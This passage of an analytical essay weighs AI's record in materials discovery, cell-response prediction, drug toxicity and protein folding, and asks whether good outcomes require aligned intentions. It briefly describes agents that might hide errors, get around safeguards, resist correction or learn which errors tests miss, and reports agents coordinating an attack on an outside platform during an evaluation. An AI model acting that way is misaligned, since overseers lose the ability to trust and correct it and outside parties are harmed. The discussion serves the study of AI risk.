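The original paper reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, and human help raised the count to 43. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 43 and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds, in which elements share positions, rather than the ordered crystals the A-Lab was trying to make. A chemist can usually check which was made, because an ordered crystal often produces X-ray peaks that a disordered one lacks. Leeman and colleagues argued that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable, and that anyone claiming a new material must first rule out known ones.

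In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, so the official count is now 36 of 57 targets. In the paper's title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, "inorganic" has replaced "novel".

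The figures of 36 and zero differ partly because the two groups used different criteria. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if its elements are partly mixed, whereas Leeman and colleagues asked whether the product differed from every known compound. The A-Lab showed that robots can make dozens of compounds they have never tried in under three weeks, which could be very useful to chemists, but it has not been shown to have discovered any new material.

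### MatterGen's one test compound

GNoME proposes crystals and then filters them, while Microsoft's MatterGen tries to generate crystals that already have a desired property. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it on 607,683 crystals by gradually scrambling their elements, atomic positions and repeating unit, and teaching a network to reverse the scrambling. To generate a crystal, MatterGen starts from a random arrangement and unscrambles it step by step. Further training on crystals with known properties lets a user ask for, say, a strong magnet.

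The team checked 1,024 generated crystals with DFT and found that 75 per cent were stable, counting as stable anything up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The A₃B crystal at −0.15 would have passed. Only 3 per cent of the generated crystals were below the hull.

The team tried to make four candidates in the laboratory and succeeded with one, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆). Their target for its bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, was 200 gigapascals, and they measured 169. They also reported that the two metals were disordered in the sample but ordered in the predicted structure.

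Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was not new. Chemists had reported a tantalum-chromium oxide with the same disordered structure in 1971, and MatterGen's own data included it. The older compound has equal amounts of the two metals, whereas MatterGen's formula has twice as much chromium as tantalum. But Juelsholt refitted the team's X-ray data and found a chromium-to-tantalum ratio of only about 1.3 to 1 in the sample. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and can distort the estimated composition.

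MatterGen's defenders can reply that nobody had reported the compound's exact formula before. Chemists disagree about when a new ratio within a known family counts as a new material, and Juelsholt accepts that a precise ratio can matter if it improves a property. Here it did not, because the older compound's bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals is closer to the target. Juelsholt's critique concerns one compound, and among MatterGen's other published predictions, Juelsholt identified only some iron oxides as probable versions of known materials. Still, the team had made only this compound, so the paper's laboratory evidence for new materials is very weak.

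### A study to disregard

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a widely praised 2024 paper on AI and materials discovery. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents after they began to use an AI tool. It should not be counted as evidence that AI makes materials scientists more productive, and arguments in other articles that rely on it should be discounted.

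### What chemists had made by late 2026

The best recent test comes from the University of Florida. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, took 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc:

| What formed | Number of targets |
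|---|---|
| A new compound with the predicted order | 3 |
| Another ordered or nearly ordered crystal with the intended formula | 5 |
| A crystal in which elements shared positions | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Three of the five crystals in the second row were already known. In three of the 11 disordered cases, the X-ray data were not sufficient to determine whether the predicted order was present. The databases contain many predictions from conventional calculations as well as from AI, so the results apply to GNoME only indirectly. But they suggest that being on such a list is weak evidence that a material will form, at least with this method. Of 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another.

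Di Gianluca and colleagues also found that the targets that formed shared three properties. They were below the hull in one of the databases, had a low predicted risk of disorder, and had atoms that would return to their places after a small push. Eight of the 11 targets with all three properties formed, and none of the other 23 did. If the pattern holds up, chemists could use it to discard most of the bad candidates before trying to make them. But the team noticed it after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new compounds.

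Expert knowledge can help even more. In an earlier project described by Di Gianluca and colleagues, Gautier and colleagues searched a single, well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 new compounds they attempted. Another group tried to make 15 candidates from a much less familiar set and made none of them.

It is harder to tell whether GNoME's own predictions have helped chemists make anything. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) lists 17 GNoME crystals that match recent experiments, but the experimenters may not have used GNoME. As of late 2026, no product on sale appears to contain a crystal that GNoME or MatterGen proposed first.

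Materials research therefore only partly supports the repeatability claim. AI learned to predict computed energies quickly and well, much as AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures. But biologists can use an accurate protein structure immediately, while most of the work of finding a useful material remains even after AI has accurately predicted a hypothetical crystal's energy.

### From a predicted crystal to a product

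Someone first has to make the crystal, and a stability prediction doesn't include a recipe. Only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their targets. Of its 17 clear failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and the team made two of those targets by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all 381,000 of GNoME's crystals, so chemists have to choose which ones to try.

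A useful material needs several properties at once, and knowing that it is stable does not show whether it has them. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 GNoME crystals that might conduct lithium ions well enough for use in solid-state batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that the paper's examples contain elements such as tellurium and iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltage. Oxides and fluorides withstand the voltage but hold the lithium too tightly.

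Chemists may need to study known crystals more than they need a longer list of new ones. Leslie Schoop, one of the A-Lab's critics, told 404 Media that scientists know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals already on record. Cheetham and Seshadri found in earlier work that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring compounds that chemists already had. Narrow systems could also help by predicting the properties of known crystals.

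Many crystals that work are too expensive to use. The three new compounds from Florida all contain platinum, which makes up about 90 per cent of the weight of two of them. The team was testing predictions rather than looking for a product, but a manufacturer would need an extraordinary property to justify that price. Designers can include cost in the search from the start. Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to propose magnets that avoid elements with risky supply chains, although they tested these only by calculation.

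A method that works for a few grams of powder may give uneven results in a large furnace. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a robotic system that ran 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals to improve their brightness and colour purity, then scaled up production 30-fold. Rainbow had an advantage because chemists already knew how to make this family of materials. A manufacturer of an entirely new crystal would also have to develop the process, then sell the crystal at a price that competes with the material it replaces.

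## What kinds of problems can a narrow system solve?

AI now predicts protein structures and weather well enough for daily use, while its record with new materials is much weaker. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis said that a problem suited to AI should have a vast number of possible answers, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. As Hassabis and Manyika describe it, a system learns from the data or the simulator which answers are plausible, then uses the objective to guide a search among them.

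The objective and the data matter more than the first condition, which is a reason to want AI but hardly a reason to expect it to succeed. Most hard scientific questions have too many possible answers to try one by one. Humans have about 20,000 genes, for example, so a biologist could switch off any of 200 million pairs. Weather forecasting doesn't fit the condition well, because it is difficult due to the amount of computing the equations take, not because forecasters are searching for the best of many possible atmospheres.

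Hassabis's conditions concern whether developers can build an accurate system. For anyone to benefit from it, people also need an easy way to check its answers, so they know which ones to trust. Users must also be ready to act on a good answer. When AlphaFold came out, for example, many crystallographers already had X-ray data and lacked only a template to interpret it.

### Where the data and the tests came from

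DeepMind did not have to create these conditions for proteins. AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had added to the Protein Data Bank over nearly five decades, mostly with public money. Determining 150,000 structures at roughly $100,000 each would cost about $15 billion. This turned out to be just enough data, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. AlphaFold also used billions of protein sequences that biologists had collected for many other purposes.

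Checking predictions in CASP, the blind test that AlphaFold won in 2020, took little extra work because it relied on experiments that biologists were doing anyway. CASP also showed when methods weren't improving. Hassabis says in his lecture that results had barely improved for a decade before DeepMind first entered in 2018. He also says that experimenters needed an average error below 1 Å, which gave researchers a clear target.

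Weather services' earlier work had made forecasting just as suitable for a narrow system. ECMWF trained its AI model on about 64,000 states of the whole atmosphere from its reconstruction of past weather, one for every six hours from 1979 to 2022. A physics-based model had helped to produce this record, so forecasters had both data and a simulator. Checking a forecast takes almost no effort, and forecasters were already used to comparing several models before issuing a warning.

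For materials, quantum-mechanical calculations supplied the training data and a quick check, but the check covered only a crystal's energy. Low energy is an imperfect guide to whether chemists can make a crystal, and a crystal that can be made may still not be useful.

| Problem | Objective | Data or simulator | Checking an answer | Users ready to act | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
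| **Protein structure** | Match the experimental structure | 150,000 structures and billions of sequences | Expensive, but CASP borrows new experiments | Yes | Close to experimental accuracy for most single proteins |
| **Weather** | Match the recorded weather | Four decades of records and physics-based models | Almost free, within days | Yes | In daily use |
| **New materials** | Low computed energy | Quantum-mechanical calculations | Cheap for energy, slow for making the crystal | Few | Long lists of crystals, no known product |
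| **Cell responses to gene changes** | In dispute | Millions of cells, but few kinds of cell | A laboratory experiment | Yes | Often little better than simple formulas |
| **Drug toxicity** | Hard to define, since harm depends on dose and patient | Few drugs with known effects in people | Animal and human trials | Yes | Trials still necessary |

### Predicting how a cell will respond

Hassabis has wanted for more than twenty years to build a virtual cell, a simulation realistic enough that biologists could explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory mainly to confirm them. One step towards it is to predict how turning a single gene up or down changes the activity of other genes. Biologists can measure these changes by counting the RNA molecules that each cell makes from each gene. They have published such measurements for a great many cells, so the problem seems to meet all three of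 Hassabis's conditions.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately crude formulas. Five of the seven were foundation models, which had first trained on large general collections of cell data. In one test, experimenters had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The rival formula, which used no data on pairs, simply added up the separate effects:

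prediction for A and B = result for A + result for B − result for neither

Suppose a third gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5 in an untouched cell, 7 when gene A is turned up and 6 when gene B is. The formula predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 when both are turned up. Because it only adds the separate effects, it can never predict an interaction, such as two genes having a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Even so, all seven models had substantially larger errors than the formula.

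None of the models found the interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from an untouched cell. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had identified about 5,000 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. In a separate test on genes missing from the training data, no deep-learning model consistently did better than predicting the average of the responses it had trained on.

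The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and it drew several replies about how to score predictions. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that common scores reward a model for giving much the same answer every time. Suppose a change to one gene alters 30 others by one unit each, out of 10,000. A model that predicts no change has a total squared error of 30. A second model predicts the 30 changes but is off by 0.1 on every gene, for a total of 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. The first model scores better, although only the second is informative to a biologist. If we count only the 30 genes that changed, the second model scores better, with an error of 0.3 against 30.

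*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) tested 13 scores on 14 datasets. Deep-learning models beat the simple baselines on the scores that reliably separated good predictions from uninformative ones, and in some cases they also beat the formula that adds effects. This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored the pairs on only the most strongly changed genes, and the formula still performed best.

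Part of the disagreement comes from mixing easy and hard cases. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* reports that simple rules nearly solve about 40 per cent of the evaluations across nine datasets, which leaves little for a better model to add on those evaluations. The hardest task seems to be predicting a response in a new kind of cell. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets and found none that did this consistently. Accuracy fell as the new cells became less like the ones in the training data.

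### A CASP for cells

The Arc Institute, a biomedical research institute in California, runs a yearly blind test called the Virtual Cell Challenge, modelled on CASP. More than 300 teams made final submissions in the first contest. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines. On one of the three scores, the average error across all genes, almost every model did worse than the baseline. Teams could raise another score by exaggerating their predictions. CASP never had quite this problem, because everyone could agree that a predicted atom should be in the same place as the real one.

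The second contest was harder. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in kinds of cell for which they received no examples of any response, though they could use any other data (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Results came out in November 2026, and DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top five teams all started from real measurements of gene changes in other cells and adjusted them. These measurements were easy to find because 298 of the 300 genes appeared in experiments on two other well-studied cell lines.

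The adjustments were too small. Arc compared each gene's effect across different cells and found a similarity of 0.55 in the real experiments, but between 0.77 and 0.89 in the leading models' predictions. The models had learned what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each kind different. They also predicted many effects that did not occur. A typical change in the real experiments significantly affected 22 to 44 other genes, while the winning model typically predicted about 500 on the validation data. A biologist who followed up the predicted genes would waste most of the effort.

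### Drug toxicity

Predicting whether a drug will harm people is probably harder still. The Arc Institute attributes most clinical trial failures to two causes, drugs that work poorly and drugs that have unintended side effects. A chemist can cheaply test whether a molecule kills cells in a dish, but harm to a patient also depends on the dose, how the liver breaks the drug down, and what else the patient is taking.

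The records a model would need to predict drug toxicity in people are sparse and misleading. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. In a trial that gives it to 3,000 people, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent, so the drug will usually look safe. Companies also abandon molecules that poison animals, so nobody learns what those molecules would do in people. Protein data have gaps too, but published structures are less likely to mislead than trials of drugs with rare side effects.

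Tests on cells offer a partial substitute, but even there the models have trouble with new chemistry. *VCBench* (2026) found that nine models had limited ability to predict how three kinds of cancer cell respond to compounds missing from their training data. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) ran a similar test that held back whole areas of chemistry, and found that the choice of score changed which model ranked first. A drug company could therefore choose the wrong model by using the wrong score. Neither study measured toxicity, which would also require predicting how a cell's response affects a patient's health.

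### Hassabis's conjecture

Hassabis has a deeper reason for optimism than AlphaFold's success. He told Manyika that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time, which suggests a pattern that a neural network could learn. In his Nobel lecture, he turned this into a conjecture that any pattern found in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary rather than a quantum computer.

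Protein folding illustrates the idea. A protein folds within milliseconds, so it can't be trying every possible shape, and something in the physics must guide it towards the right one. AlphaFold learned enough of the resulting regularities to predict the final shape. Hassabis allows for exceptions, and suspects that some problems would take impractically long to solve without a quantum computer.

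A more cautious view is that AlphaFold's problem was unusually well prepared. Most proteins have one main shape, which is the same in any laboratory, whereas a cell's response to a gene change varies with the kind of cell. Billions of evolved sequences contained clues to protein shapes, and there is no comparable natural record of how cells respond to interference. The CASP contest had also tested predictions of protein structure for 26 years before anyone solved the problem, while the equivalent contest for cells has existed for two years.

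The two views are compatible, because a pattern can be learnable in principle even when the examples needed to learn it don't exist. This makes the conjecture hard to test. One of Hassabis's examples of stable natural structure is the behaviour of a cell, but he can fairly blame the poor results so far on a shortage of data. The cautious view is more useful for deciding what to expect from narrow systems over the next decade or two. It accounts for the success in weather, where the preparation was just as good, and for the mixed results in materials, where researchers had prepared the energy calculation but not the chemistry that follows. The repeatability claim is therefore right about well-prepared problems, but it is much less clear how many of them there are.

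### Why famous successes mislead

AlphaFold, AlphaGo and the weather models are famous because they worked. Three successes could come from four attempts or from three hundred. Researchers have less reason to publish a model that failed, and journalists less reason to write about it. Hassabis's lecture also lists eye disease, harmful mutations, fusion and matrix multiplication among AI's achievements, but it doesn't list the problems that his laboratory tried and abandoned. We wouldn't expect a Nobel lecture to include that list, but without it nobody can calculate a success rate.

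Hindsight also makes Hassabis's three conditions look more useful than they are. We know 150,000 protein structures were enough only because AlphaFold worked. Someone who applied the conditions to cell responses a few years ago might well have predicted another AlphaFold, since the problem had vast numbers of possible experiments, numerical scores and data on millions of cells. The conditions would be more convincing if people used them to make public predictions about unsolved problems and then counted how many were wrong.

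Developers' own comparisons can also make a model look better than it is. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that the paper introducing scGPT, one of the foundation models, compared it with a simple linear model that seems to have predicted no change for any gene it had not seen. Such a baseline is easy to beat. Blind contests are a good remedy because the organisers choose the test and publish everyone's scores.

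Another bias affects which problems scientists attempt. Economists call it the *streetlight effect*, after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. If scientists choose problems that already have good data, AI's record will overstate how well it would do on the problems that matter most. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson think AlphaFold reduced this effect within protein research, because its users tended to study less familiar structures. But they can't rule out that AI draws scientists as a whole towards problems that suit it.

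### Could funding create more problems like protein folding?

If data is often what's missing, governments and charities could pay for it. The evidence from cells is fairly encouraging, provided they pay for the right kind. In tests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, training on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped very little, but earlier training on experiments that changed genes, even in a different cell line, helped a simple linear model beat everything else.

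The sequencing company Illumina won the 2026 contest and credits its Billion Cell Atlas, which records responses to gene changes in more than 200 disease-related cell lines (Illumina, 2026). According to DeepTech深科技, Illumina's lead over the second team was about five times the gap between second and seventh place. This suggests that its data helped, though its statistical methods may explain some of the lead. Two independent researchers with no laboratory came second by cleaning and combining 222 public datasets from 128 published studies.

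More data alone won't be enough. Arc's 2025 dataset covered 300 gene changes in one kind of cell. Covering all 20,000 genes in 200 cell lines would take four million such measurements, about 13,000 times as many, and that leaves out pairs of genes, drugs and doses. A useful model therefore has to predict most of the missing results. *The Delta Gap* (2026) suggests that current models also don't make full use of the data they have. In one test, a method that copied the response to a similar known gene change reached a correlation of 0.211 with the true response. Always choosing the best matches would have raised the correlation to 0.592.

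For materials, a sensible investment might be a public archive of attempts to make crystals, including the failures, which chemists seldom publish. Robot laboratories like the A-Lab could fill it fairly quickly, and a model trained on it would learn to predict which materials form in a furnace as well as which have low energy. A regular blind test would cost little by comparison. The Virtual Cell Challenge's grand prize is $100,000, about what it costs to determine one protein structure by experiment.

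This approach is much harder to apply to drug toxicity, because the most informative data would come from giving people molecules that are likely to hurt them. Funders could instead pay companies to release the results of abandoned drug programmes and improve the reporting of side effects after approval. Those records would still contain little data on the molecules that a toxicity model most needs to recognise.

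## Do these cases show that good outcomes need no aligned intentions?

Even if few other problems are as well prepared as protein folding was, the successes so far support an argument about alignment:

1. AlphaFold and the AI weather models have no intentions.
2. Their effects have been good.
3. So an AI system can have good effects without having aligned intentions.

It is tempting to add another step:

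4. So general agents could have good effects without aligned intentions too.

The argument works as far as step 3. The weather models, like AlphaFold, learned from correct answers that no prediction could change, so there is equally little reason to think they have intentions. Nobody has yet shown that GNoME or MatterGen helped anyone, so the evidence of good effects comes from proteins and weather. Those benefits are real, though smaller than the publicity suggests, and there is no sign that harms have cancelled them out.

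AlphaFold shows that an AI can be beneficial without being intent-aligned, but few people who work on alignment seem to deny this. In Hubinger's implication, for example, intent alignment is part of a sufficient condition for good effects, not a necessary one. A pocket calculator is also useful without having intentions, but engineers understand every step it takes. AlphaFold is a more interesting case because it learned its method from data and nobody can fully explain that method. A system can therefore be opaque and far better than people at its task, and still do good without intending to.

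### What a predictor's record implies about agents

Step 4 does not follow. People worry about unaligned agents because an agent chooses its actions for their effects. If its goal differs from what people want, it may have a reason to hide its mistakes, get around safeguards or stop anyone from correcting it. AlphaFold does not choose actions for their effects, so we would expect it to have a good record whether or not the worry about agents is justified.

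Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that general agents without aligned intentions would be dangerous, and that a protein predictor would have a good record with probability 0.95 in either case. After learning of AlphaFold's record, this person should put the chance at:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5

Nothing has changed. The record does count against a broader worry, that *any* powerful system trained on data will do harm unless it has good intentions. If that were true, AlphaFold's good record would have been less likely, with a probability of perhaps 0.2. Someone who began with a 50 per cent belief in the broader worry should now put it at:

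(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

AlphaGo and the plasma controller are slightly better evidence about agents, but their range of actions was too narrow for them to do what people fear from a general agent.

Tests are also more likely to stay reliable for a predictor than for an agent. Suppose a laboratory's tests catch 95 of every 100 wrong structures. AlphaFold returns the same structures however the laboratory tests them, so the tests should work about as well next year. An agent that benefited from unnoticed errors could learn which errors the tests miss, and the tests would then catch fewer than 95 in 100. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on an outside platform during an evaluation. AlphaFold and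 the weather models have no means of doing this kind of harm.

Anthony Aguirre illustrates this difference in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* by comparing "a chainsaw, versus a pet tiger". He writes that being a tool does not make an AI system inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe. A chainsaw can take off a leg, but only if someone picks it up and starts it, whereas a tiger can attack on its own, perhaps after years of good behaviour. Ten years of safe work with a chainsaw would give its owner no evidence about whether a tiger is safe to keep.

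Aguirre, though, thinks the danger depends on more than a system's goals. He considers systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability the most dangerous. He counts AlphaGo among the least problematic because it is narrow and easy to control, so on this view some agents are more like tools than like animals with their own goals.

### Choosing to build only predictors

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that we do not need to know how unaligned agents would behave if we never build any. Society could build only systems like AlphaFold, and AlphaFold's record would then be directly relevant to what people were building.

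The reply first assumes that such systems can provide enough of what people want from AI to justify giving up the rest. This is close to the replacement claim, which AlphaFold's record doesn't establish.

It also assumes that everyone who could build general agents will refrain. If nine laboratories build only predictors and a tenth builds an agent, people still face the risks of that agent. Aguirre thinks even tool AI is manageable only "if there is will and coordination", and it would presumably take more of both to keep every company and government from building something more powerful and more profitable.

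Finally, predictors would have to remain separate from agents. Anyone can give an agent access to AlphaFold, and that agent's goals matter even if AlphaFold is harmless on its own. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, the companies behind AlphaFold, are already developing both kinds of system. In *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), they offer trusted partners "AI models and agents" for work against infectious disease. One of these agents, AlphaEvolve, can improve the algorithms that analyse genetic material for signs of a new outbreak.

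So the reply supports a policy of not building general agents, under which nobody would need to align one. It gives no reason to think that alignment is unnecessary if the policy fails.

### The people around the system

AlphaFold's good effects depended on people's good intentions. Someone has to choose the question, read the answer, check it and decide what to do with it.

DeepMind made many of these choices before most biologists had seen a prediction. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) recount in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* that the company consulted more than 30 experts in fields such as biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to publish them with clear labels. Many of them also argued for free access, and the experts encouraged DeepMind to support neglected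 fields. It later worked with a nonprofit that develops drugs for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, which mainly affect poor people. A different company could have trained an identical network and sold the structures to a few drug firms. The effects would have been very different, even though the two networks would not have differed in their intentions.

Users of the database have responsibilities too, as Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023) leave it to them in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* to interpret the predictions prudently. According to the paper, parts with a confidence score above 90 out of 100 are generally accurate enough for detailed work, such as studying the site where a drug would bind. Parts below 50 often look like loose spaghetti and probably have no fixed shape. The database gives coordinates for these parts as well, so a user who ignores the scores will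 see a definite position for an atom that has none. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis said the team added the scores so that biologists would know what to rely on without having to understand machine learning.

Careful people then check the answer before acting on it. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, tested its idea about fertilisation, and hurricane forecasters compare several models.

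If these people have bad intentions, or trust a wrong answer, a system without goals can still do harm.

### Misuse

The best-known demonstration of misuse began as a thought experiment for an arms control conference in Switzerland, whose organisers had invited a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how others might misuse AI for drug discovery. Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed their own software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had generated 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent. They made none of the molecules and published the result in 2022 as a warning. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an account from a co-author's university, quotes them as saying that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

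King's College London describes all 40,000 molecules as highly toxic, but the software only predicted this, and such predictions are often unreliable for unfamiliar molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes more cautiously that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a design program, not that the new molecules were poisonous. The result matters for the argument about intentions because such programs are, in the review's words, "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise". The software was not benevolent when it searched for medicines, and it did not become malicious when its users had it search for poisons instead.

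Intent alignment would not necessarily have helped, because an AI that tries to do what its user wants will try to help a user who wants a poison. A system that refused would help more, and developers do train general chatbots to refuse such requests. A program that only scores and varies molecules has no information about why someone wants them, so people have to decide who may use it and for what.

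Aguirre points out in *Keep The Future Human* that someone with enough money could already hire chemists to develop a weapon, but would first have to find them and persuade them to do something clearly illegal and dangerous. Capable software could remove the need to find and persuade anyone. Other obstacles remain for now. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, note that people need scientific expertise to use narrow biological models effectively, and someone must still make anything designed with them.

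AlphaFold is much less worrying than a design program because it describes proteins and does not propose new ones. The experts DeepMind consulted before the first release thought it would not make harm with proteins meaningfully easier. After consulting more than 50 experts over the years, DeepMind judged that AlphaFold 3 added no material risk compared with similar tools already available to anyone. This is a fairly weak standard, since ten releases could each add an immaterial risk and together create a serious one. In 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse of AlphaFold, and in 2024 Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report that anyone had used a biological design model to cause harm. That is reassuring, although people planning an attack would try to keep it secret.

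### Missing viruses

The AlphaFold database originally contained no viral proteins. Hill and Stein report that DeepMind omitted them for safety reasons, while Varadi and colleagues list the omission without explaining it. The omission was a weak safeguard because a competent researcher could predict viral structures using the AlphaFold code that DeepMind had published, and the Protein Data Bank already held many viral structures from experiments.

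The omission did hinder people who study viruses in order to fight them. Lytras, Ghafari and Grove (2026) write in *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses in the Era of AI* that the large technology companies had not built the resources that virology needed. Other researchers filled the gap, producing about 4.4 million predictions in a year. By February 2026, the AlphaFold database had accepted two of their collections, with more than 350,000 and 85,000 viral proteins (EMBL-EBI, *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*). One contributor expects them to help with "existing and emergent viral threats".

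### Safeguards for models that design biology

The concern is greater for models that can design proteins or genetic sequences. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on early review of such models' risks and benefits, explains that a model able to design an antibody against influenza could also help someone make a virus more harmful. The model has no aim of its own in either case.

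Some developers have chosen not to train their models on data about viruses. But Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that other people can train a published model further on that data if it remains online. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to risky data, but that nobody should post it where anonymous users can download it. Developers also have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so they have to guess. According to a report that Axios describes, developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments.

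DeepMind has become more cautious since it released AlphaFold 2 to everyone. When it opened a free server for AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it blocked a small number of viral sequences to try out screening users' requests. For general models such as Gemini, it now studies possible threats, tests the models against them, adds safeguards and monitors use. It gives its latest systems to trusted researchers for work on vaccines, and is adapting its watermarking technology so that DNA manufacturers could recognise AI-designed sequences.

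These measures are reasonable, but vetting the users of design models may prevent some good uses along with the bad ones. Much of AlphaFold's benefit came from open access, and many of its users in poorer countries might not have qualified as trusted partners or thought of applying. The case for openness still looks strong for a model that can only predict the shapes of existing proteins, but it is weaker for one that can propose new biological agents, because a single misuse could outweigh a great many useful results.

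### Confident error

A system can also do harm when everyone involved means well, usually because its capabilities are not robust. The failure is worse when the system gives a wrong answer with too much confidence. For example, if nobody had corrected overconfident monsoon forecasts, they could have led farmers to plant too early.

Viruses mutate quickly, so a newly discovered viral protein may have few recognisable relatives from which AlphaFold can infer its shape. Lytras and colleagues report that a significant minority of viral predictions are inaccurate and have low confidence scores. These errors are fairly easy to handle, because biologists can see the low score and try another method. In some cases, a model that does not need an alignment of relatives has produced a better structure.

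High scores on wrong answers are more dangerous. Suppose 20 amino acids, all placed very confidently, surround the site where a chemist wants a drug to bind. About one in ten such placements is wrong, by the estimate that Hill and Stein cite. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 20 were in the right place would be

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12 per cent. Real errors probably cluster, which would make a completely correct site more likely than that. Still, a chemist who trusted the scores without an experiment could spend months designing molecules for a pocket with the wrong shape.

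Better intentions would not correct the predicted shape. An assistant that sincerely wanted to help the chemist but relied on the same prediction would recommend the same molecules. It might warn the chemist if it recognised that the protein was unusual, but recognising this depends on capability. Whether or not a system has intentions, developers have to test it on cases unlike its training data, and users have to check important answers independently.

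One advantage of a system without goals is that it won't resist correction of its errors. In July 2022 a numerical bug spoiled about 4 per cent of the structures in the AlphaFold database, or more than eight million. These structures also had low confidence scores, so attentive users had some warning. Varadi and colleagues report that a November update replaced the faulty coordinates and kept the old files available for comparison. AlphaFold had done nothing to hide the mistake, so the team could simply publish new files once it understood the bug.

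## Which valuable tasks seem to need open-ended agency?

AlphaFold and the weather models return an answer, and people do the rest. Much valuable work continues after a single answer. A doctor who receives one test result has to decide what to test next, and a chemist whose crystal failed to form has to work out why. Such work seems to require open-ended agency, which means pursuing a goal over many steps in an unrestricted setting while choosing one's own subgoals. People have always supplied this agency themselves, which leaves open whether an AI ever has to.

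### Signs that a task needs an agent

Suppose dozens of people in a town fall ill and a health officer has to find the cause. The officer's next step depends on what the last one revealed. If interviews point to a restaurant, the officer samples its kitchen, and if they point to one district, the officer tests the water. This dependence alone doesn't require much agency, because software can follow a flow chart. A chart for five tests with two possible results each needs only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 boxes. Ten tests with three possible results each need (3¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 2 = 29,524 boxes, which a computer can store easily.

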